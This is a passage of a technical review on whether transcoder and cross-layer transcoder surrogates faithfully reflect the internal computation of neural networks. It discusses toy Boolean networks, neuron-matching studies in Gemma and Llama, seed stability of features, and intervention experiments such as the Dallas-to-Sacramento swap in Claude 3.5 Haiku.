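When the answer is true, the original has three active neurons, for example e, g and i. A CLT can replace them with one feature that writes to e and g at the first layer and to i at the second. Its combined write direction has length √3, so with c = 1 the replacement reduces the sparsity penalty by 1.35λ, the same as for the datapoint feature.

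We can also count active features over all 16 inputs for three surrogates that reconstruct both layers exactly. Some surrogates use features that each respond to a single input combination. For example, ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is active only on (1, −1, 1, −1). The original network has active neurons on 12 of the inputs, so 12 such features are enough to reconstruct both layers.

| Surrogate | Average active features, first layer | Second layer | Total |
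|---|---|---|---|
| One feature for each original neuron | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 12 lookup features, plus one feature for i | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 12 lookup features that also write i | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

Only a CLT can use the last and sparsest of these surrogates. Per-layer transcoders can also replace the first layer's neurons with a lookup table, but they need an active feature in the second layer to produce i.

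The CLT that Lange and colleagues analysed had about two active features per input, more than any surrogate in the table. They tuned the penalty to reach that level, so training did not find the sparsest accurate solution. The count shows that a strong enough penalty favours skipping the second step, but does not fully explain why this CLT skipped it.

Lange and colleagues trace the incentive to how the penalty measures a feature that writes to several layers. It uses the length of the feature's write directions joined into one vector. With N write directions of length 1, that length is √N, whereas N separate features have a total length of N. An early feature that is already active can therefore write to more layers with little increase in the penalty. They suggest adding up the lengths for each layer instead, though they had not yet trained a CLT this way.

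A reader of their work tried a similar change on CLTs for the language model Qwen 3 and saw little difference in how the active features were distributed over the layers. The tanh in the penalty may be part of the reason. In the toy model, adding the lengths separately raises the shortcut's total from √3 ≈ 1.73 to √2 + 1 ≈ 2.41, but tanh levels off at 1, so the penalty rises only from 0.94λ to 0.98λ, still well below the 2.28λ for three separate features. Limiting how many layers ahead a feature can write, which Lange and colleagues also suggest, would prevent long shortcuts but still allow short ones.

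### Is agreement on new inputs enough?

In the comments on an online post about the experiment, one reader asked for an input on which the CLT's output differed from the original network's. The reader took faithfulness to be about behaviour on inputs unlike the training data. Georg Lange replied that faithfulness is a stronger claim than that. Two models could both multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and no new input would distinguish them. The reader did not dispute this definition, but cared about an unfaithful circuit only if it led to wrong predictions on inputs unlike the training data.

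Another reader thought a faithful one-layer CLT was possible for this task, in which case the missing step might not matter. Lange disagreed because the real circuit has two steps. He argued that a one-layer CLT could reconstruct the outputs "always and everywhere" and still not show how the original network solved the task.

That concession goes too far for the Boolean network, because the bent crease guarantees that every one-layer version is wrong on some real-valued inputs. The reader's standard would therefore count against the CLT here too, if someone tests inputs other than 1 and −1.

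The two standards give different results for the network u = ReLU(x), v = ReLU(u − 1). A CLT that computes ReLU(x − 1) directly is right for every x, so it passes the reader's test, but it fails Lange's. If we run the original network at x = 3 and set u to 0 before the second layer, v falls from 2 to 0, while the CLT still predicts 2. This CLT is adequate for someone who only wants to predict the unmodified model's outputs, but it would mislead someone who plans to remove a capability by disabling neurons. If "new situations" include changes to the network as well as to its inputs, then unfaithfulness does lead to wrong predictions, and much of the disagreement disappears.

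### Many explanations of one network

Each original network so far came with an agreed description of its steps, but several descriptions can fit a network even when we have full access to it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on Boolean tasks and checked every explanation of certain kinds. They found several error-free subnetworks, or *circuits*, and several algorithms for the same network. They also found several interpretations of a single circuit, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes.

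A network can contain several circuits for the same task. Suppose a network contained both Lange's two-step calculation and the one-layer version, and added their outputs. The total would be 2 when the answer is true and 0 when it is false. Deleting either part would change the 2 to a 1 and leave every yes-or-no answer the same. Each part is then a complete circuit for the task, although the network uses both.

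A single circuit can also have several interpretations. In Lange's network, e and f are never on together, and neither are g and h, so only 9 of the 16 on-off patterns of these four neurons occur. A logical rule for i must be correct on those nine patterns but can give either output on the other seven, so 2⁷ = 128 different rules fit the data. Two of them are "(e or f) and (g or h)" and "at least two of the four are on". They disagree when e and f are on and g and h are off. The formula for i then gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which matches "at least two", but the network never produces this pattern by itself.

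Interventions can narrow the choice of candidate circuits. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, part of an online series on this problem, examines the circuits of a small network trained on XOR, using four tests that copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Several candidates scored perfectly when the tests replaced the activations inside the circuit, but one set of neurons scored highest when they replaced everything outside it. Versions of that circuit with the same neurons and different connections all had the same scores, so the tests identified which neurons were in the circuit but not how they were connected.

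*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up to the work of Méloux and colleagues, varied how small networks are trained on Boolean tasks. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity, such as a penalty on the size of the weights, correlated only weakly with uniqueness. Task complexity was a strong predictor. Simpler tasks reduced the networks to one causal pathway, but with more redundant circuits. These results concern sparsity in the original network, not in a surrogate, but they give little reason to expect sparsity alone to single out one explanation.

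Separate networks trained on the same task can also differ internally. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether a sequence of zeros and ones has contained an odd or an even number of ones so far. All reached 100 per cent accuracy. To find which hidden units carried the answer, the researchers replaced the activations of a chosen set of units with those from a run on another sequence, and checked whether the output then matched the answer for that other sequence. The smallest set that worked more than 90 per cent of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. In ten networks, the size of this set changed during training while the accuracy stayed the same.

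*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also cites work on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) in which small changes to the training settings or starting weights led networks to learn qualitatively different algorithms. So even a surrogate with the original's architecture, trained on the same task, might not learn the same algorithm.

### From toy networks to trained ones

The Boolean network is a counterexample to the claim that a CLT with sparse features and perfect reconstruction on all its training data must show the original network's steps. But we can't infer from it or from Olah's network how often CLTs fail to show a language model's steps, and some of the two networks' properties make them poor evidence about that frequency.

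The Boolean network has only 16 possible inputs, so a lookup table needs 12 features. A network with 40 true-or-false variables would have about a trillion possible inputs, far more than any transcoder has features. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that this might force a surrogate to keep more of the intermediate steps. But a surrogate for a language model only needs shortcuts for combinations that are common in its training text. Both toy networks also give each quantity its own direction and contain no attention, so they leave out two of the main complications of real models.

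Multiple circuits also occur outside toy models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, also from ICML 2026, reports circuits in language models that perform well on the same task but share very little structure.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) uses a network between these extremes, a five-layer language model trained on short children's stories, with only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer allowed to be active on any token. The neurons are unusually easy to interpret. For example, one responds to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story. Because each MLP layer's output is a sum of eight known vectors, the researchers could compare a surrogate's features with the neurons that computed the output.

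They trained transcoders on the middle layer with the same width as the layer, and in the main test with the same number of active units. An exact copy was therefore possible. They also trained sparse autoencoders on the layer's output. For each neuron, they found the feature with the most similar direction, measured by the cosine of the angle between the two (1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones). The average results for the neurons' write directions were:

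| Surrogate | Active features | Reconstruction error | Average best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 4 | 2.4% | 0.66 |
| Transcoder | 8 | 0.9% | 0.71 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 0.7% | 0.72 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8 | 3.6% | 0.46 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 16 | 2.5% | 0.47 |

With eight active features, the transcoder reproduced the layer almost perfectly, but the average match corresponded to an angle of about 45 degrees. For the read directions, the average was 0.56, or about 56 degrees. Random directions would average about 0.24 in a space of this size, so the transcoder had recovered much of the mechanism, but far from all of it. Retraining the transcoder with other random seeds hardly changed the averages.

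The transcoder with four active features and the autoencoder with 16 have almost the same error, but their matches are 0.66 and 0.47, so error alone doesn't show which surrogate matches better. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the transcoder's advantage to its task, because it must reproduce the layer's response to its input and not just find a convenient way to rebuild the output. This supports the view that imitating a computation reveals more about it than imitating only its results.

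An average of 0.71 could mean that most features are moderately wrong, or that some neurons have near-perfect matches and others have none. In the second case, parts of an attribution graph could be reliable, but a researcher would need some way to tell which parts.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary dense layer with only 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer, which it did with an error of 7.8 per cent. Each sparse neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined four unrelated functions that separate neurons perform in the sparse layer, including predicting body parts after "own" and expressions of time after "upon".

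## Measurements on language models: which features have counterparts

The match of 0.71 in the sparse model trained on children's stories is an average, so it doesn't show how much the match varied between features. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied ordinary language models, comparing 13 public transcoders with the MLP neurons that the transcoders replace in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They found that some transcoder features closely copy a single neuron, but most don't.

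### Features that copy a neuron

In these models' gated MLP layers, each neuron computes two numbers, g and u, using weights w_g and w_u. Its activity is σ(g)·u, where σ is a smooth relative of ReLU, so it is strongly active only when g is large and positive and u is far from zero in either direction. The neuron responds most strongly along w_u + w_g when u is positive and along w_u − w_g when u is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign of its activity. The two units have different read directions and write in opposite directions.

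A *neuron feature* is a transcoder feature whose read and write directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same neuron (above 0.6 in some of the counts). Such a match almost never occurs by chance. In a layer of Gemma 3 4B, where directions have 2,560 entries, a random direction's highest cosine similarity with any of the 20,480 read directions would be about 0.08.

Neuron features are a minority of a transcoder's *dictionary*, its full list of features, but they are active much more often than the others. Two-thirds of the way through four Gemma 3 models, with the threshold at 0.6, their shares were:

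| Model | Share of the dictionary | Share of all feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

At a threshold of 0.7, the share of activations, averaged over the second half of each model's layers, ranged from 14 to 59 per cent and exceeded 40 per cent in nine of the 13 transcoders. The share is usually lower in early layers. In Gemma 3 12B, for example, it was 12 per cent in the first half and 43 per cent in the second. Attribution graphs show the same pattern. Neuron features made up at least 40 per cent of the nodes in the last third of the layers for every transcoder tested except one, which had about 38 per cent. In the first third, they never made up more than 33 per cent.

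Features with matching weights also tend to be active at the same time as their neurons. In a sample from Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how well a neuron's activity predicts whether the feature is on, with a score of 1 for perfect prediction and 0.5 for guessing. The median was about 0.998 for features whose read directions had a similarity of at least 0.85 with the neuron's, and about 0.66 for those with a similarity between 0.5 and 0.7. However, the typical neuron feature on the layer they examined was active about a third as often as its neuron, so it covers only some of the contexts in which the neuron is active.

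Activity alone would be a poor way to find counterparts, because it can give too many candidates. One feature in Gemma 3 4B responds to a broad range of character positions within a line of text. The activity of 462 neurons correlated with the feature's at above 0.7, but none had a similar read direction.

### Do the slopes match?

Two units with similar weights should also respond similarly to small changes in the input. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this with the Jacobian. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum over its active features, so they could calculate how much of the agreement came from each group of features. They measured agreement as the cosine similarity between the two matrices, treating each as one long list of numbers. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the results were:

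| Features included | Similarity to the MLP's Jacobian |
|---|---|
| All | about 0.3 |
| Neuron features only | about 0.3 |
| All others | about 0.05 |

A similarity of 0.3 is low because, even with the best scaling, a matrix with that similarity accounts for only 0.3² = 9 per cent of the squared size of the MLP's Jacobian. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, since a few dozen features can't reproduce a matrix built from thousands of neurons. But an equal number of the original neurons, chosen by their activity, scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher in late layers without any training.

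The neuron features match the MLP's Jacobian partly by definition, since a feature that copies an active neuron reproduces one of the Jacobian's terms. The result for the other features is more informative, because together they could have approximated the Jacobian as mixtures of neurons, but they contributed almost nothing to the match except in the last few layers.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also built replacement models from the original neurons. They kept only the most active neurons at each layer and trained a linear correction to the output. These models had larger reconstruction errors than transcoders, but their predictions were closer to the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders capture improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the correction's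 training loss directly rewarded low KL divergence and the usual transcoder loss does not.

### Retraining with another seed

A training run's *seed* determines its random starting weights. The seed doesn't affect the original MLP layer, so we might expect a feature that reflects something in that layer to reappear when researchers retrain the transcoder with a different seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders, differing only in seed, on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a feature as recurring if the other run had a feature with a similarity above 0.7 in both its read and write directions.

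| Dictionary size | Recurring features | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

In the smallest dictionary, about 94 per cent of neuron features recurred, compared with about 9 per cent of other features. In the largest, about 91 per cent of neuron features and about 1 per cent of other features recurred. A dictionary 32 times as large had only about twice as many recurring features.

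By contrast, JumpReLU transcoders with 262,000 features had about 13,000 neuron features but 67,000 recurring ones. At least 54,000 features therefore recurred without matching any single neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain them. The activation function may not be the only cause of the difference, since a TopK transcoder of the same size, trained with the same code as the JumpReLU ones, had 28,000 recurring features, compared with about 20,000 in the other training set-up. According to the paper's abstract, only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP. This describes the TopK runs better than the JumpReLU ones, and most of the 13 public transcoders use JumpReLU.

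The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order. They matched features one to one, once by read direction and once by write direction, and counted a feature as shared only if both methods gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. The two runs shared 42 per cent of their features in one layer of Pythia-160M and 30 per cent in one layer of Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of features appeared in only one run. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. TopK autoencoders were less stable across seeds than ReLU autoencoders with a penalty on total activity.

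Many of the unshared features were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test. The feature paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. So a feature can be easy to interpret and still not reappear in another run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that we should treat a set of features as a useful way to divide up activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

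### Different features, same space

A feature that fails to recur need not be noise, because two runs can describe the same thing with different features. Suppose one run has features in the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has

(⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔)

Both sets of directions span the same three-dimensional space. But no direction in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any in the other, so none would count as a match at a threshold of 0.7.

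In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared 96 sparse autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none, and the average feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of runs. Paulo and Belrose found a lower rate, but they used larger dictionaries and also required the read directions to match. The features that almost never reappeared were concentrated in a smaller set of directions than the stable ones, and different runs found much the same set. In synthetic data with known features, the autoencoders likewise recovered the space those features occupied but not the features themselves.

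The unstable features were also less important to the model. Removing them did much less damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction than removing stable features, even though four times as many unstable features were removed to allow for their lower activity. The descriptions of unstable features also mentioned fragments of words more often.

A recurring space is less useful for an attribution graph than recurring features, because two runs with the same space can still give different nodes and edges for the same prompt.

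The conference abstract of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* recommends stability across seeds as a practical filter for faithfulness. This filter removes features that depend on the seed, but it would not remove errors that every run shares. Olah's datapoint feature, for example, would probably form again in another run with the same data and penalty. The 54,000 unexplained JumpReLU features could therefore reflect patterns across several neurons or be products of the shared data and training method.

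### How far features move from their starting values

A trained transcoder can also retain traces of its random starting values. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the read directions of transcoders with 262,000 features before and after training.

In the TopK transcoder, the median similarity between trained neuron features and their starting directions was close to zero. For the other features, the median was 0.48, and many were above 0.8. Two unrelated directions in this space would typically have a similarity of about 0.02, which means that the directions of many of these other features still depend heavily on the random start. Neuron features are active more often and so receive more training, but this did not fully explain the difference in similarity.

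In the JumpReLU transcoder, most features that were ever active turned substantially away from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron. Most of the features that stayed close never became active. So the claim that features without a matching neuron barely move applies to TopK transcoders, though the evidence for JumpReLU comes from a single run.

If features keep their starting directions, a shared seed can create false agreement between surrogates. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that it had used the same seed for every sparse autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection. They suspect that the shared seed helped an earlier study match features between neighbouring layers.

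### Starting from the neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski then changed only the starting values, keeping the same architecture, data and loss. In *neuron initialisation*, each feature's read direction starts as that of a randomly chosen neuron plus a little noise, and its write direction starts at zero.

When a transcoder with 256,000 features was initialised from neurons instead of randomly, the share of features whose read direction had a similarity above 0.5 with a neuron's rose from 11 to 92 per cent. For write directions, the share rose from 12 to 93 per cent. The fit hardly changed. In a comparison with 32 active features, unexplained variance rose from 19.5 to 20.9 per cent with neuron initialisation, while the KL divergence fell from 1.29 to 1.16.

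Two very different dictionaries can therefore have almost the same loss, and which one training produces can depend on something as incidental as the starting values. A researcher who saw only the loss could not tell whether most of a transcoder's features resembled neurons or hardly any did.

Training mostly preserved a similarity that the researchers had put there, so the 92 per cent does not mean that nearly all features now have counterparts. About 69 per cent of the features still did not closely match any single neuron in both directions. Neuron features that emerge from a random start are better evidence, because their match comes from training on the layer's behaviour.

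In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on different amounts of data, up to 500 million tokens, and found a similar gap between fit and features. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to that of the full run. But for one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, only 2 per cent of the features closely matched those of the full run. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did.

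Ghosh and colleagues also prove, under four assumptions, that the features from smaller and larger samples converge as the data grow. One assumption is that all solutions with the lowest possible loss have the same features, apart from their order. This is an identifiability condition on the autoencoder's own training problem. Even if it holds, it implies only that well-trained surrogates agree with one another, and they could all still differ from the original model.

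### Structure spread over several neurons

A feature without a matching neuron may still have a counterpart in a pattern across many neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features and neurons that detect common word pairs, such as "social security". For each of 1,500 pairs, they chose the feature and the neuron in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that best distinguished the pair from near misses containing only one of the two words. The text that most strongly activated the chosen unit contained the pair in 75.6 per cent of cases for features and in almost none for neurons.

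Together, eight neurons from a single layer were enough to distinguish the pairs from near misses almost perfectly. The transcoder therefore combined in one feature information that the model spreads over several neurons. This doesn't establish that the model treats the pair as a unit, because a sparsity penalty favours a separate feature for any common combination. Whether such features appear also depends heavily on how researchers train the transcoder. In Qwen 3 4B, the success rate was 21.7 per cent for one kind of TopK transcoder and 2.6 per cent for another.

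When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons at layer 22 become active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding fragments such as "red" and "ted". None of them is specific to red, whereas a TopK transcoder has features that respond only to the word "red". The write direction of one of these features has a similarity of 0.73 with its closest neuron, but 0.85 with a weighted sum of four neurons. This feature may well have a counterpart in the joint activity of those four neurons.

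Jacobian tests can undervalue features that represent the joint activity of many neurons. Suppose 100 neurons with perpendicular read and write directions always become active together, each with the same effect. A transcoder with one copy of each neuron would match their combined Jacobian exactly. A single feature that reads and writes the average of their directions could reproduce their output whenever they are active together, but its Jacobian would have a similarity of only 1/√100 = 0.1 with theirs, because it responds wrongly when one neuron changes alone. A low score therefore shows that the feature doesn't reproduce the neurons separately, but it could still represent what they do together. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they tested only first-order agreement and did not study weak activity or combinations of dozens or hundreds of neurons.

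Their study of addition in Llama 3.1 8B also gives a reason not to dismiss weaker matches. Earlier research had traced much of the model's addition to 28 neurons at layer 18. In a public transcoder for that layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features that write in the same output directions. Of these, 63 closely matched neurons in their write directions and 24 matched less well. They subtracted the features' contributions from the layer's output and measured the model's accuracy at addition:

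| Contributions removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 63 close matches | 75.2% |
| The 24 weaker matches | no noticeable change |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

Removing all 87 features caused a much larger drop than removing only the 63 stronger matches. This suggests that the 24 weaker matches also contribute, although Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as probable artefacts of training. The two groups seem to overlap in what they contribute, so the effect of the weaker group is visible only when the stronger group is missing.

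### Cross-layer transcoders and a memorised licence

The evidence that features have counterparts is weaker for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). In two public CLTs, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more of its output a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any neuron in the layer it reads from (correlations from −0.59 to −0.93). They describe this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections do not follow the original computation. Some of this mismatch could be harmless, since a feature that combines similar neurons from several layers need not closely resemble any one of them.

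In the Boolean network that Lange and colleagues built, a CLT skipped the second of two steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* also gives preliminary evidence of a similar effect in language models. If CLTs tend to move later steps into earlier layers, those layers should have unusually many active features. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 active on average. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the per-layer transcoders, the number was similar across layers. The researchers also trained the per-layer transcoders jointly, so joint training alone does not explain the difference.

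Attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B shifted in the same direction. Lange and colleagues added up the positive contributions to the most likely next token, layer by layer, over several dozen prompts. With per-layer transcoders, the total grew roughly in proportion to depth. With a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), nearly all of it came from the first two layers. Other researchers had trained the two surrogates separately, so this comparison is less controlled than the one in GPT-2.

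CLTs are designed to produce some shift towards early layers, since they can represent an amplified feature once, at the layer where it first appears. This could explain the measurements, but the CLT could also be leaving out real intermediate steps.

Lange and colleagues therefore examined one prompt in detail. The MIT licence, a standard text attached to much open-source software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. The two kinds of transcoder lead to opposite explanations:

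- **Per-layer transcoders.** One group of features promotes forms of "sell", and another promotes verbs in the present tense. Together they favour "sell" over "selling" or "sold". On this account, the model uses its general knowledge of grammar and adds a small memorised correction.
- **Cross-layer transcoder.** Features that promote "sell" connect mainly to features in the first two layers, which either identify particular tokens or are active on almost any text. There is no counterpart to the group for present-tense verbs. On this account, the model has simply memorised the passage.

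To test whether the present-tense features were specific to the licence, the researchers generated 20 other prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs. The features became active at the expected places in 11 of them and in none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing the features changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. This is evidence that the features' write directions can control a verb's form. It is weaker evidence that the model normally uses them to complete the licence, since pushing activations in a direction can change an output even if the model produces that output another way.

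Lange and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth for Gemma. The model may complete the licence by a shallow lookup, in which case the CLT is right and the per-layer transcoders have added a step the model does not perform.

If the present-tense features take part in the prediction, the CLT's graph omits a step, and if they don't, the other graph includes a false one. So at least one of these two publicly available surrogates misrepresents Gemma on this prompt. Comparing surrogates with each other can reveal such an error without showing which surrogate contains it.

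Comparing a surrogate's weights with the original's can identify a candidate counterpart. If a feature starts from random values and ends up with the read and write directions of a particular neuron, the match cannot plausibly be a coincidence. But a counterpart must also play the same causal role, and a match in weights does not show how later layers use the neuron's output. Failure to find a match is less conclusive, because researchers have searched only among single neurons and a few small combinations.

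### Open models as surrogates for closed ones

Outside researchers can't see the weights of many commercial models, so some study open models instead. Chlenski and colleagues tested this practice in work presented at ICML 2026, and concluded in their abstract that agreement in predictions "substantially overstates" agreement in behaviour. The median squared correlation between models was 0.45 for the effects of deleting whole sentences and 0.17 for the effects of deleting single words. Measurement noise was not the main reason for the low figure for sentences, since repeating the measurements on the same model gave at least 0.91.

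The full paper adds an important qualification. On yes-or-no questions, two competent models will both lean towards "yes" when that is correct and towards "no" when it isn't. This alone produces a high correlation over all questions, even if the models disagree about which cases are clearer. Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within each group of questions:

| Questions | Agreement on answers | Agreement on deletions |
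|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer "yes" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer "no" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| "Yes", both models correct | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| "No", both models correct | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Much of the gap disappears when the correct answer is held fixed, and the gap reverses when both models are right. So the overall figure for predictions partly measures whether two models get the same questions right. It is a poor measure of whether they rely on the same evidence, but we can't conclude that models' answers always match more closely than their reasons.

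Similar internal activity was also an unreliable guide to how deleting a sentence would affect another model's answer. Among the open models, attention patterns were closely correlated, with a median squared correlation of 0.90 when averaged over heads. Yet one model's attention to a sentence explained only about 0.2 per cent of the variation in how much deleting that sentence affected another model's answer. Deletions also tended to change different models' final activations by similar amounts (0.84), but how far those changes pointed towards "yes" or "no" was much less consistent across models (0.20).

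An open model can still be useful for some prompts. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence in a passage most influenced GPT-4o's answer. In the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's own answer, Qwen identified the right sentence 82 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for random guessing and 63 per cent for a simple word-overlap method. On the other prompts, it was right 47 per cent of the time. Selecting the prompts on which Qwen was most confident did not improve the result.

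## Interventions: what can tie a surrogate's parts to the original

No choice of inputs can distinguish two models with the same function, but an *intervention* sometimes can, because it changes a value partway through a network's computation and lets the remaining steps run as usual.

### Why changing the inside adds evidence

Suppose a network turns an input x into an internal state h(x), then turns that state into an output g(h(x)). Many different pairs of h and g give the same output for every input, so choosing inputs alone cannot distinguish them. Setting the internal state directly shows what g does by itself, even with states that no input would produce. This is why setting u to 0 reveals that a CLT computes ReLU(x − 1) without going through u, although no input reveals it.

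Interventions can also distinguish networks that recording alone cannot. He and colleagues studied networks of five unreliable on-off units in which an observer records only three. Each hidden unit has a number that measures how reliably it follows its rule, and even an unlimited recording depends on the two hidden units only through the product of these numbers. Hidden units with values of 0.8 and 0.4 would look the same as units with 0.64 and 0.5, since both products are 0.32. Setting the state of one hidden unit at the start makes the recordings differ.

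### From Dallas to Sacramento

Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew an attribution graph for this prompt using a CLT with 30 million features, and grouped related features by hand. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also includes a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin".

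The researchers then tested the graph on Haiku itself by inhibiting one group of features at a time, setting it to a negative multiple of its normal activity. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those that promote saying a capital, and Haiku's output changed to other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features left the "Texas" features largely unchanged. The researchers also took "California" features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, Haiku's output changed to "Sacramento".

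Only part of this experiment is independent of the surrogate:

| Part of the experiment | Source |
|---|---|
| The directions in which to change Haiku's internal state | The CLT's features |
| The labels "Texas" and "California" | The researchers, from texts that activate the features |
| The size of the change | The researchers |
| Direct effects on features before a chosen layer | The set-up, which guarantees agreement with the graph |
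| Effects on later layers and on the answer | Haiku |

The fourth row follows from how the researchers intervene. They hold the activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so nothing there can contradict the graph's direct effects. Lindsey and colleagues call this part of the validation trivial. After that layer, the graph can fail because mechanisms missing from it overwhelm the predicted effect, or because a chain of several steps in the graph does not exist in Haiku. The researchers therefore regard changes in the model's answers as their most important evidence.

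"Sacramento" came from Haiku, and the CLT could not have produced it there. The result shows that Haiku's later layers respond to this change roughly as they would to a different state. It doesn't show how much Haiku normally relies on the Texas step. To see why, suppose the model adds up support for each capital, where T and C are the strengths of "Texas" and "California" and D is a memorised link from Dallas to Austin. Normally T and D are 1 and C is 0. Here are two possible models:

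| | Mostly memory | Mostly two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Support for Austin | T + 2D | 2T + D |
| Support for Sacramento | C | C |
| Normal run | Austin 3, Sacramento 0 | Austin 3, Sacramento 0 |
| Swap with T = 0, C = 1.5 | Austin 2, Sacramento 1.5 | Austin 1, Sacramento 1.5 |
| Swap with T = 0, C = 3 | Austin 2, Sacramento 3 | Austin 1, Sacramento 3 |

A strong swap makes both models answer "Sacramento", even though the Texas step supplies only a third of the support for Austin in one of them. A weaker swap makes them give different answers. The strength of an intervention is therefore part of the evidence. Lindsey and colleagues report that swaps that replaced Texas with something other than a US state needed stronger injections. Strength also matters for inhibition, since holding a feature with activity 4 at −4 changes it by 8, twice as much as removing it would.

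The researchers labelled and grouped the features before they measured the effects, which limits how far they could fit the explanation to the result. But they say they got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are a biased sample. The Dallas result is good evidence about one prompt, but we can't infer much from it about how often such graphs are right.

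### A partly independent check

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the graph primarily explains the substitute model. It explains the original only if the substitute is faithful, and the usual test, matching outputs, cannot establish faithfulness. They compare the CLT to a model organism in biology, such as a mouse studied in place of a human. Biologists have had to ask when conclusions about a model organism carry over to the organism it stands in for, and Šekrst and Geld think interpretability researchers have adopted the approach without paying enough attention to that question.

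They concede, however, that the Dallas test "keeps some independence from the substitute", because the features belong to the transcoder but the researchers read the effect from the original model's answer. A substitute that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that don't appear. They think this reduces the problem without removing it, and they treat the Dallas case as the best available standard. They add that the work doesn't scale, because each graph takes a lot of human effort.

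The paper also suggests that the check would have refuted an incorrect explanation. That claim is too strong, because an intervention refutes only explanations that predict a different result from the one observed. In the table above, it would be wrong to say that the first model relies mainly on the two-step route, yet the stronger swap would still succeed.

### How many interventions a claim needs

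He and colleagues turn this point into a theory of measurement. A claim about a mechanism has the form F > c, where F is a quantity such as the share of interventions that succeed. The experimenter has a fixed set of actions, each of which prepares a state and records an outcome. A *certificate* is a rule for when to assert the claim. If the claim is false, the probability of asserting it under this rule is at most α.

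What matters is how different the true mechanism θ looks from each mechanism θ′ that would make the claim false. If the experimenter spends a share wₐ of the trials on action a, the information per trial is

D* = max over w, min over θ′, of Σ wₐ · KL(θ's outcomes for a ‖ θ′'s outcomes for a)

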